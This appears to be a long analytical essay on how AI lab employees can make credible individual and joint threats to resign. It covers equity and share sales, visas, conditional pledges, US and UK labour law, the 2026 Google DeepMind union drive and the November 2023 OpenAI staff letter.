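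A lab may believe an employee's threat to resign without fearing the loss, which depends on her skills and not on her opinions. If only a few people can keep a large training run going, the lab can't replace one of them with a more contented person who lacks the skills. If plenty of people can do her job, managers may prefer a successor who makes less trouble. Google's managers seem to have taken that view of Timnit Gebru.

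The objection therefore defeats a threat if the employee believes it and her managers know she does, or if a capable and more compliant replacement is easy to find. Safety staff are vulnerable on both counts, because they are likely to think it matters who does their job, and a lab in a hurry may not mind if their successors are less thorough. An engineer who worries about AI risk but thinks her own caution makes little difference can make a much more effective threat, because she would give up little influence by leaving, while the lab would lose a great deal.

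### Shares, share sales and listings

The largest financial tie is usually unvested equity, which an employee forfeits if she leaves. She keeps her vested shares, and the money from selling them can support her after she quits.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, cites reports that its roughly 5,300 employees hold equity worth $232 billion, or almost $44 million each on average, though early employees presumably hold much more than recent recruits. An employee whose next block of shares is worth several million dollars has a strong reason to stay until it arrives, and is usually due another block after that.

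A listing should eventually loosen the tie, because staff can turn vested shares into cash. But existing holders normally have to wait some months before they can sell. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported in August that Anthropic was considering longer waits than usual, while planning to let holders sell some stock in the listing itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported that a November 10 filing gave the earliest dates on which holders might be able to resell restricted shares.

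An employee who resigns during such a wait normally keeps her vested shares, so she loses nothing by leaving early. But she can't sell them until the wait ends, and she loses money if the price falls. Anthropic (2026) sold its shares at $83 each. They opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and closed at $88.30 that Friday, with insiders still unable to sell billions of shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). An employee with 100,000 shares saw their value fall by $2.3 million in three days without anyone resigning. If a mass resignation frightened investors, those who resigned would bear part of the loss themselves.

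OpenAI has not yet listed, but about 600 of its employees sold $6.6 billion worth of shares in October 2025, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the rest averaged about $8.3 million. Only staff who had held their shares for two years could sell, which excluded recent recruits. Many long-serving employees can therefore afford to resign, while a newer colleague on the same team may have most of her wealth still to come.

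Founders have traditionally discouraged employees from selling large amounts of stock before a listing, because those who are already rich may work less hard. 36氪 suggests that OpenAI allowed such sales partly to stop Meta and others from poaching its staff. The sales also gave employees the money they would need to leave.

Staff have continued to sell shares, and Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, put total sales by OpenAI and Anthropic staff at $14 billion by June 2026. In August, OpenAI reportedly bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Leaving before a listing is less risky when a lab buys shares from former employees. Earlier in the year, Anthropic staff sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion of shares that investors had wanted to buy, possibly because they expected a better price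 after the listing.

A researcher who plans to give most of her shares to charity may mind losing them by resigning just as much as someone who plans to keep them, since the charities would get less. She might even feel that she has no right to make the sacrifice on their behalf.

### Visas, notice and exit agreements

Many AI researchers in the United States need an employer's sponsorship to stay in the country. Someone on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor, obtain a different immigration status or leave. A large rival can arrange sponsorship in that time, but a new non-profit would find it much harder. Staying is also much harder for someone who wants a few months to think before taking another job.

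Visas can also weaken a joint threat. If 10 of the 40 researchers in the earlier example could not risk losing their visas by leaving, the lab would expect to lose only 30. L would then fall from $3 billion to about $2.1 billion, assuming the delay rises linearly between 10 and 40 departures. A promise from another employer to hire the whole group would remove most of this problem.

The law on joining competitors varies by location. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce non-compete clauses against ordinary employees, so a researcher can move straight to another lab as long as she takes no trade secrets. British courts enforce such clauses if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some of its British staff from joining rivals for up to a year while continuing to pay them. The pay makes the wait easier, but a researcher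 may worry that her knowledge will be out of date after a year away from the field. The lab also has less to fear from her leaving, because rivals cannot use her knowledge while she waits. The clauses do little to stop someone who wants to leave AI altogether.

British contracts often require senior staff to give several months' notice, which lets a lab train a replacement and so reduces L. But notice can also help the people who give it. An employee who has resigned with three months to go has made her choice, and her managers still have time to concede and ask her to stay. Schelling used the legal term "last clear chance" for this position, in which only the other side can still prevent the damage. An American engineer who gives the customary two weeks leaves her managers little time to reconsider.

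Until 2024 OpenAI could also put financial pressure on people who had already left. In May of that year the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that its documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of anyone who refused, which employees normally think of as their own. If the researcher in the example had $5 million in vested shares, she would have had to either risk losing them all or give up the public effect of her departure, which she valued at $0.5 million. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

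The terms could have lowered p even though OpenAI never used them, because an employee thinking of leaving could not know that the company wouldn't use them. They also protected the company from one part of L, the harm a well-informed critic might do.

### What makes managers believe it

An offer from another employer is probably the most convincing evidence that an employee will resign, because it shows where she would go. An offer with a deadline is better still, since managers can't wait to see if she calms down. But an offer may also lead them to think she is bargaining for more pay. She can counter this by saying in advance that she won't accept a raise instead of the change she wants, though not everyone who says this will stick to it.

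Savings make a threat to resign more believable, because someone with $10 million in the bank can afford to lose her next block of shares. But Thomson noted that some of the most senior officials, rich and famous men, kept quiet because they could not bear to lose their connection with power. Rich researchers at a leading lab may feel the same about losing access to the newest models.

Publicly committing to resign makes it harder to back down, especially if many colleagues do the same. Managers also learn of the threat early, which gives them time to prepare replacements or to remove the person first.

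Managers can also judge a threat by what people have done before. A researcher who once left another lab on principle has shown she is willing to do it, and several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in this way. But managers also learn from who stays. Those who stayed through the last dispute are, on average, less likely to leave over the next one, so a series of individual resignations can lower p for everyone who remains.

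Giving up shares is harder to fake than a statement. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety, left after four months, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Stock vested only after six months, so he left with none, and he told Axios he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. Other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly those from Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably already received their shares.

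Coxon's loss makes it hard to argue that he exaggerated the power of Anthropic's models to make himself rich, though he kept his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, and so still had money and a stake in the industry. The sacrifice came too late to give him any bargaining power, because Anthropic could no longer keep him by changing its plans. It could only make managers think it more likely that his colleagues might resign too, and probably not by much, since someone who leaves a lab after four months gives up fewer friends, less influence and less unfinished work than someone who leaves after four years.

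## How separate employees can make one joint threat

Unlike Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic alone, the 40 researchers in the worked example leave together and cost their lab $3 billion. But each of the 40 has her own shares, visa and view of the lab's plans. Each decides separately whether to join a threat and, if the lab refuses, whether to act on it. In the concession condition, n is the number of people who make the threat, which can be far smaller than the number who would leave if they knew the others were leaving too.

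### Why willing people stay

The person who starts a joint threat takes most of the risk. Until others sign, managers can treat them as a lone critic and may be glad to see them go, as Google's managers apparently were with Timnit Gebru. In spring 2026 a Meta employee in London changed their name on internal platforms to "Union Rep" and began asking colleagues to organise, but would talk to Bansal only anonymously, for fear of reprisals.

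People also don't know what their colleagues think. Suppose 60 of a lab's 200 researchers would leave if at least 39 others did, but each of the 60 believes that only ten people feel the same way. All 60 stay, and each takes the others' silence as confirmation. They could correct the mistake by talking frankly, but if a researcher confides in the wrong colleague, her manager may hear of it.

Even employees who know they have plenty of support may prefer to let others take the risk. If the lab delays a model, employees who kept quiet and kept their shares get the delay too. This temptation is weaker for a threat to resign than for a strike, because nobody has to leave if the threat works, but it returns in full once the lab refuses. If 41 people have promised to leave and 40 departures would stop the model, each of the 41 can tell herself that her own departure isn't needed.

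*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, shows how much can depend on a single person. In his model, a person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does. His main example was a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to resignations. Suppose 100 employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The employee with threshold 0 resigns whatever anyone else does. The employee with threshold 1 then resigns, followed by the employee with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have left.

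Without the employee whose threshold is 1, the employee with threshold 0 still resigns, but nobody left will follow just one person, so there is only one resignation. The two workforces have 99 people in common, and the average threshold has only risen from 49.5 to about 50, yet an observer might conclude that the first was furious and the second fairly content. The small number of resignations over Project Maven is therefore poor evidence of how many Google employees would have left if enough others had left too.

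Granovetter's own version replaced the employee who has threshold 1 with someone who has threshold 2, and again only one person resigns. But nobody in this version has a threshold above 99, so all 100 would be willing to leave if they were sure that the other 99 were leaving, and they only need a way to resign at the same time.

Better coordination can deal with the fear of going first, but it can't make up for a shortage of willing people. If the employee with threshold 1 were missing, the person with threshold 99 would have only 98 colleagues, so she would stay. The person with threshold 98 would then be one short, and so on through the lower thresholds.

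### How a conditional pledge works

A conditional pledge is a promise that takes effect only if enough others make the same promise. Some fundraising sites work this way, charging donors only if a campaign reaches its target. For a threat to resign, the steps might be these:

1. Organisers write a single text that states the demand or the red line, what the signatories will do, and when. Everyone has to sign the same text, because 40 people with 40 slightly different conditions will not leave on the same day.
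2. They set a threshold, such as 40 signatures, below which nobody has promised anything.
3. Someone checks that each signatory works at the lab and signs only once. A work email address is the obvious proof, but the employer may be able to read the messages. A lawyer or a union could look at a payslip instead.
4. The person or system that holds the names keeps them secret until enough people have signed. If the pledge falls short, managers never learn who was willing.
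5. Once the pledge reaches its threshold, every signatory learns who the others are. If the text makes a demand, the organisers deliver it with a deadline, and the signatories leave if the lab refuses. If the text names a red line, they leave when the lab crosses it.
6. Signatories can withdraw freely before the pledge reaches its threshold, and must withdraw if they change jobs. Afterwards they can't, since one withdrawal could release everyone else.

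The threshold should be higher than the number of departures that would persuade the lab. In the worked example, winning 90 days of extra testing took at least 17 departures. Suppose managers think each signatory has an 80% chance of resigning. From 17 signatories they would expect about 14 departures and a delay of 67 days, so they would refuse. They would have a reason to accept only if at least 21 people signed.

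A pledge that takes effect only if every signatory is willing to leave is also easy to break. If there are 40 signatories, managers need to win back only one. If the pledge takes effect with 30, they have to win back 11. But a cautious researcher may refuse to sign a pledge that could commit her to leaving with only 29 others.

Secrecy protects the signatories but hides the information that would encourage others to join. Organisers can publish a running count without names, which helps if the number is high. If the count stays at 12 for three months, managers can conclude that they have little to worry about. Organisers might therefore do better to publish nothing until the pledge has reached perhaps half its threshold.

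### Two proposals from 2026

In May 2026 someone worried about AI risk proposed a conditional work stoppage across the industry. Each signatory would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months once N people at every frontier lab had made the same promise. The proposal left both numbers open. It named seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. First, a survey would ask researchers under what conditions they would act. A website would then collect the pledges and publish a count for each company, using labels such as "Org. A" instead of company names.

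The proposal followed the example of synthetic biologists who recently decided to halt work on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe. Instead of resigning, signatories could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research. All of these would be easier than giving up a job for good, though a lab could dismiss people who refused to work.

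Unlike the threats that the concession condition describes, this stoppage would involve no demands on employers, so a lab could not prevent it by making a concession. It was meant to slow the field for a few months and draw the attention of governments and the public. The proposal's author thought that even an incomplete pledge would carry more weight than an open letter, since signatories would be offering to give something up. That seems right if thousands sign, but if only a few dozen do, labs could cite the count as evidence that their staff are not very worried.

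Requiring every lab to reach N addresses the fear that careless labs would overtake careful ones that stopped, but it also makes the pledge much less likely to take effect. If each of the seven companies had a 70% chance of reaching N, independently of the others, the chance that all seven would reach it would be about 8%. Leaving out the two Chinese companies raises it to 17%. The true chances might be somewhat better, because success at one lab would probably encourage staff at the next. One reader of the proposal estimated that the labs he trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, so a one-year pause would achieve little without them.

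Later in 2026 another writer proposed something closer to a joint threat, a contract in which a lab's employees agree to resign if the lab crosses stated red lines. The writer complained that labs had repeatedly attracted careful researchers with promises about safety and then broken them. Under the contract, a third party would hold the signatures and tell the employer only how many there were. An encrypted system might replace the third party. Callisto, which began as a way to report sexual assault, alerts a lawyer only when enough people have named the same person.

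The contract could also be useful before any dispute. If 200 employees had signed at one lab and none at another, a job candidate would learn something about both labs. A lab that takes safety seriously might even welcome signatures. In terms of the concession condition, they would increase what the lab would lose by breaking its promises, which would make those promises more believable.

The work stoppage and the contract both remain proposals. The person who proposed the stoppage could not lead it and offered the idea to anyone who wanted to take it up. The contract's proposer suspected that it was too naive in some way. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that either pledge had opened for signatures. OpenAI's staff gathered enough names within three days in November 2023, but they were reacting to a crisis that everyone could see.

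### Red lines that hold

The hardest part of the contract is deciding what should trigger it. The table gives four invented red lines and their likely weaknesses.

| The staff resign if the lab ... | How the lab might respond | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| starts racing its rivals | Deny that it is racing | Early, but nobody could say exactly when |
| releases a model above a set size without 30 days of outside tests | Train a model just below the limit, or call the release a preview | Before most of the public uses the model |
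| lets AI systems run its research without outside review | Argue that people are still in charge | Probably too late |
| has not published a whistleblower policy by March 1 | Publish a weak policy | On a known date |

If the contract's red line is vague, each signatory can decide that the lab has not crossed it, and those with the most unvested shares will be the most tempted to do so. But the lab's lawyers can look for ways around an exact red line. The writer who proposed the contract expected a lab indifferent to safety to do this, keeping to the wording while it continued to make its models more capable.

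Signatories could ask an independent panel to decide whether the lab has crossed the line. This would stop 40 people from reaching different verdicts, but the panel would have to interpret the same wording. It would also need facts that employees may have promised to keep confidential. A panel of people the signatories already trust, with a week to decide, would probably still be better than leaving each person to judge alone.

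Timing is a separate problem. Few people will give up millions of dollars because a model behaved badly in one test, so managers won't believe a threat to resign over a minor event. But if the red line is a disaster, or a system that can do the researchers' jobs, the lab may no longer need them by the time it crosses the line. A useful red line is an event serious enough to leave over and early enough for the departure to matter. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about which events qualify.

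Setting a deadline for the lab to do something, as in the last row, avoids part of this problem. Outsiders can see whether a policy exists on March 1, and it is up to the lab to act. Signatories could set the same kind of deadline for publishing an outside evaluation. Deadlines work less well for decisions the lab makes in private.

Even a well-written pledge can fail if managers approach the signatories one by one after the lab refuses. In April 2026 more than 600 people whom Oracle had laid off sent the company a joint letter asking for better severance pay. According to Bansal, Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters. The workers sent those too and got nothing. They had already lost their jobs and had no leverage, so the case is weak evidence about researchers whom a lab wants to keep. But managers at a lab could separate signatories more politely, by offering each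 one a private conversation about her concerns.

A pledge to resign isn't much use as a legal contract either, because a court is very unlikely to order someone to leave her job on the grounds that she promised her colleagues she would. The signatories have to rely on reputation and friendship, or on a deposit like the one Schelling's house buyer made. They also have to accept that their employer's rivals may carry on as before.

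### What American labour law allows

Unions have dealt with most of these problems for over a century, and the writer who proposed the resignation contract first considered a union. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) cites official figures showing that only 3.7% of Americans in "computer and mathematical occupations" belong to a union. The largest American unions of technology workers are an association of about 2,100 at the University of California and a guild of more than 700 at the New York Times.

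The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that a Baltimore employer had to take back seven non-union machinists it had fired for walking out of a freezing workshop. The Act protects people's interests as employees, so it is unclear how far it would cover a protest over AI risk. A demand for the right to refuse certain work fits the Act much better than a demand to delay a model that might endanger the public.

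The Act excludes supervisors, defined as people with the authority to hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, if they use independent judgement in doing so. If a team leader fits this definition, a lab could legally dismiss them for joining a protest. The people whose departure would do the most damage are therefore among the least protected. However, a senior title alone does not make someone a supervisor, and a team leader who only coordinates experiments might still qualify as an employee.

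An employer has to bargain with a recognised union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". This duty mostly doesn't cover decisions about the direction of the business. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company did not have to bargain over its decision to close part of its operations, only over the effects on its staff. By analogy, a lab could probably decide to release a model without consulting the union, but it might have to discuss who has to work on the model and whether they can refuse. A union can raise business decisions too, but it can't insist on discussing them if the employer declines.

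Strikers also risk losing their jobs. In *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), the company had brought in operators from other cities to replace striking telegraph operators in San Francisco. The Supreme Court ruled against Mackay because the company had refused to take back five men who were active in the union. But the Court also said that an employer may keep strikers' replacements, and this remark became the rule for strikes over economic demands. Under later rulings, replaced strikers have a claim to suitable jobs that fall vacant. Workers who strike against an employer's breach of labour law are entitled to their own jobs back.

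Employers' right to hire permanent replacements makes a strike very risky for most American workers, but it should worry scarce researchers less, because it is of little use to a lab that can't find replacements. Safety staff in a lab that cares mainly about speed have more to fear, because their managers might leave the jobs empty.

The labour lawyer Matt Bruenig publicly disagreed with much of the contract proposal's pessimism about unions at AI labs, and the proposal's author then came to think that a union was possible. Another reader pointed out that ordinary union contracts already address many of the obstacles that keep researchers from acting. They can require a good reason for dismissal, help employees with immigration problems, or let shares continue to vest during a strike, while a strike fund can replace some of the lost pay. Although these clauses aren't about AI risk, a researcher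 with this protection could join a stoppage without risking her visa or several million dollars, so managers would have to take her threat more seriously.

A union also represents everyone in the group it bargains for, including people who don't share its founders' worries. The possible members in the forum post *Unions for AI safety?* range from machine-learning engineers to the sailors who transport computer chips, and the post leaves open whether AI workers share any concerns. Many engineers may want AI to advance faster than their managers do, because they enjoy the work or own shares. Some people left Google for OpenAI because they found Google too cautious. A union limited to workers who worry about safety would be more united but smaller.

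### Resigning together compared with striking

American law treats strikers as employees who have temporarily stopped work. They keep some claim to their jobs and, depending on the terms, may keep shares that have not yet vested. People who resign normally give up both, but they don't need a recognised union, a ballot or a demand that fits the legal definition of working conditions. A 1947 amendment to the National Labor Relations Act bars courts from forcing an individual employee to work.

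A court may treat a joint resignation as a strike. In 1967 New York City's teachers, whom state law barred from striking, handed in their resignations together. The courts treated this as a strike, and the union's leader, Albert Shanker, went to jail. Employees of a private lab are allowed to strike, so they don't need to present a strike as a resignation. But if they resign intending to come back once the lab gives in, a court might well treat that as a strike too.

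The organisers may be most at risk before anyone leaves, because a lab that discovers a pledge could dismiss them. If the pledge was about working conditions, they could complain to the National Labor Relations Board. If they win, they usually get their old jobs back and the pay they lost, but a case can take years, and by then the model they wanted to delay will be long out of date.

A pledge that covers several labs also raises an antitrust question, because competitors normally may not agree to withhold what they sell. American law exempts ordinary union activity by employees, but halting a whole field of research would be an unusual test of that exemption.

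### The union drive at Google DeepMind

British researchers have gone further than Americans in trying to organise a frontier lab. In early May 2026, a week after Google's agreement with the Pentagon over Gemini, staff at DeepMind's London office asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. They wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military and to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance. According to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, they also wanted an independent ethics body and the right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds. Lovely pointed out in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that the drive was not about higher pay.

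In a vote among CWU members at DeepMind, 98% supported the request. The vote was limited to members, rather than the roughly 1,000 staff the unions wanted to represent, and the CWU's public statements gave no membership figure. Google replied that there had been no vote to unionise. The result therefore shows that the members agreed, but it does not indicate n.

The CWU also said that the wider campaign would include "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini. This would let them stay at the company while delaying its most important work. It is still risky, because British employers can withhold pay from people who do only part of their job, and union members who strike without a proper ballot have little protection against dismissal. A lawful strike also has to be mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or duties, so a dispute over the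 right to refuse military work would qualify more easily than one over Google's choice of customers. None of these rules apply to British employees who resign together, as long as they give the notice their contracts require.

No research strike had been reported by December. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had supported the union before she resigned over military work, told Steinhorn she thought AI companies could not withstand a strike because their models need continuous maintenance, though she was not saying staff were close to one.

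On May 19 Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters reported that this opened 20 working days of negotiations, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body that can require an employer to recognise a union. The committee first decides whether to accept an application and then, if the two sides can't agree, which employees the union would bargain for. It accepted most applications in the year to March 2026, according to its *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026).

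The same unions had already made an application over Google UK, and the Central Arbitration Committee published its decisions on it in November 2025 (*CAC Outcome*, 2025). Google still had no recognised union in Britain six months later.

Like a conditional pledge, the recognition process has a single text, a threshold, an independent body to judge the result, and secrecy for the individual. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks employees to sign so that the unions can show the committee that they have majority support, and promises that Google will not learn who signed. Because signing does not commit anyone to resign or strike, it is a much easier first step, but managers also learn less from it about who would leave.

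The law has also made it easier for unions to reach staff. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, including those at King's Cross in London, after unions gained a legal right to enter workplaces. Recruiters in the building can partly replace the internal mailing lists that Google closed.

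In early December, DeepMind's staff had still not voted. According to Steinhorn, a ballot was coming soon, and the unions would represent about 1,200 people if more voted yes than no. The organisers hoped that more than half the office would vote. Staff told her that management had first argued that unions were undemocratic and now argued that employees could bargain only over holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts they worked on.

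Where the Central Arbitration Committee imposes union recognition, British law by default requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays, and the petition at Google UK asks to bargain over only those subjects. Winning the ballot would therefore not oblige Google to discuss its work with the Pentagon or the Israeli military. Its managers might still agree to discuss it if they feared a strike or mass resignations.

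A recognised union would still make a joint threat easier to organise. Its officials would know roughly how many people supported them, could run a lawful strike ballot on a suitable demand, and would still be there if a few leading activists resigned. This would raise n, and perhaps p as well. A union would not reduce what Google would lose by giving up military work. If it won a right of refusal, staff could refuse such work without risking dismissal, and if enough of them did, they would have the kind of veto Belfield described.

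The campaign is about military use, but its organisers don't assume that American researchers share that priority. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States worried more about AI's threat to human survival than about contracts with war departments, and that this worry might be enough to start a union movement there. The employee also said that some Anthropic staff were becoming more open to organising, partly because they worried about corporate governance changes that would concentrate power.

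## The threat by OpenAI staff to leave in November 2023

OpenAI's staff moved much faster in November 2023 than DeepMind's did in 2026. OpenAI's board gave in the night after the staff's letter threatening to resign appeared.

Much of the evidence about those days comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Musk lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, but the case made public messages and testimony from most of the people involved. The witnesses described events from two or more years earlier, and several had reputations to defend.

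### The five days

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive without asking investors. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, accused Sam Altman, the chief executive, of "a consistent pattern of lying" in a report for other directors, as Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and three other directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, dismissed Altman by four votes to none. They told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board, and he quit hours later.

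Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had no seat on the board, and its executives learned of Altman's dismissal minutes before he did. That weekend Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in an email that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. GeekWire found the email among more than 200 documents from the lawsuit.

On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could house Altman's team. OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were much more open to it, and that practical obstacles soon ended the talks. On Sunday the board made Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, interim chief executive in place of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. That night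 Satya Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

The staff's letter appeared on Monday. An early Fortune article reported more than 500 signatures, and South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported more than 700. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times, though another count was 745. Sutskever also signed, three days after voting to dismiss Altman, but the other three directors did not give in.

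On Tuesday Altman negotiated over a new board while texting Microsoft about the candidates. Nadella rejected one, and Scott gave another a "strong strong no". Late that night OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

### What the staff asked for and got

The signatories' threat was less firm than the headlines suggested. According to the text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, they wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, then that they would "take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands. They set no date, and an employee who stayed could have pointed to the word "may".

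| Demand | Result |
|---|---|
| All current directors resign | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board; D'Angelo stayed |
| The board appoints two new lead independent directors, such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd | Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined |
| The board reinstates Altman and Brockman | Both got their jobs back, but not their board seats |

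Altman also accepted an investigation into his conduct. In March 2024 it concluded that his behaviour had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board.

### Why the directors came to believe the threat

At first, the directors seem to have thought the chance that staff would leave (p in the concession condition) was close to zero. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal.

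Microsoft had offered jobs to every OpenAI employee, according to the signatories, so nobody had to look for work and colleagues could stay together. Microsoft was also prepared to match their pay and unvested equity. According to *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated in a text message that paying for employees' shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. The lower figure comes to about $32 million per employee, though long-serving staff surely held far more than recent recruits. It isn't clear how many signatories knew about the money on Monday, since their letter mentioned only jobs.

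*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility" of the threat to leave en masse. This is unusually direct evidence about p, because Toner was one of the people the staff were trying to convince. But she had a reason to stress Microsoft's part, since it makes the board's defeat look less like the board's own fault.

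Employees also had a pending share sale at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital, and possibly others, had offered to buy their shares at an $86 billion company valuation. The sale was due to close in early December, and the buyers had not yet sent the money. Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman.

Suppose an employee expected $2 million from the planned sale of employee shares. Before Altman's dismissal, resigning would have lost her that money. Afterwards, she would lose it whether she stayed under Shear or went to Microsoft, and would get it only if Altman came back. The sale therefore gave her a financial reason to sign the letter, and no longer gave her a reason to stay if the board refused to reinstate him. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

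The number of signatories grew quickly, partly because everyone could follow the count. The letter was public within hours, unlike the secret pledges proposed in 2026, and reporters updated the total during the day. The signatories included Murati and Sutskever. An employee who would sign only if 400 colleagues did (a threshold of 400, in Granovetter's terms) could see by Monday afternoon that they had.

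### Reluctant people can make a credible threat

There are good reasons to doubt that all 747 signatories wanted to leave. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that longtime employees had phoned colleagues late on the Sunday night to urge them to sign, and one employee told the outlet that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were calling staff to say "There's been an evil coup". Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

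The public count added to the pressure on staff to sign. Once more than 700 people had signed, the few who hadn't stood out, and anyone who expected Altman to win had a reason not to be one of them. The last 200 signatures are therefore weaker evidence of conviction than the first 200.

But an employee who would rather stay may still leave if she expects everyone else to go. Suppose she values a job at OpenAI without Altman at 6 if her colleagues stay, a job with them at Microsoft at 4, and a job at an empty OpenAI at 0. If q is the chance that the others leave, staying is worth 6 × (1 − q) to her, so she leaves once q is above one third. The letter convinced people that q was high, which made even those who would have preferred to stay likely to leave.

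This also means the threat could have collapsed. If the directors had persuaded a few hundred people to announce that they were staying, q would have fallen for everyone else. But they would have struggled to do so because they never gave staff a detailed reason for the dismissal. Sutskever later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, and Nadella told the court that he couldn't get a clear explanation either.

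The threat was serious even if only some of the signatories would have left. If each had a 50% chance of leaving, the board would have expected to lose about 370 people, nearly half the company, in a few days. Senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, had already resigned on the Friday.

Microsoft might have found it hard to absorb 700 people, and Nadella said in his deposition that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing". He had a strong reason to hire them anyway, because he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News. Nobody can know how many would have left, because the board gave in first.

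### What the board stood to lose

If OpenAI had been an ordinary company, L would have been close to everything it had. OpenAI would have kept its name, its models and perhaps a few dozen employees, and probably would not have survived. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and would have employed most of the people who built it. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated at the time that moving to Microsoft might delay the team's work by only four to six months.

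But OpenAI's directors were responsible for a mission to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and did not have to value the company for its own sake. The signatories complained that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever attributed the remark to Toner. A director who believes this may judge L to be smaller than D, the harm from restoring a chief executive she doesn't trust.

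Microsoft's offer also weakened that position. The race to build more powerful AI might have slowed if the staff had scattered, but if they moved together to Microsoft, they would do much the same work for a company with no nonprofit board above it. Suppose, in made-up units, that a director put D at 100 and the harm to the mission at 80 if the staff scattered and 200 if they went to Microsoft. She should not give way at any value of p if she expected them to scatter, but she should give way once p is above one half if she expected them to go to Microsoft.

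Toner's testimony fits this account. She said Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. The offer thus raised both p and L.

Asked why he had withdrawn his support for the dismissal, Sutskever said he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. He called his reversal "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

### Whose victory it was

Some people treat the episode as proof that staff can overrule even a board with full legal power. The directors could lawfully have refused the staff's demands, since no investor could vote them out. They could choose a chief executive, but they couldn't make anyone work for that person. They gave up formal control within five days, which is hard to explain if only formal control matters at a lab.

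The employees won with the support of Murati and other senior managers. The leadership team had already asked the directors to resign, according to passages of the letter in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. Google's staff had petitioned against their own managers, but at OpenAI the most powerful managers helped lead the revolt, and signing was probably safer than refusing. The case is therefore good evidence that a whole company can defeat a small, isolated board, but much weaker evidence that employees can defeat their managers.

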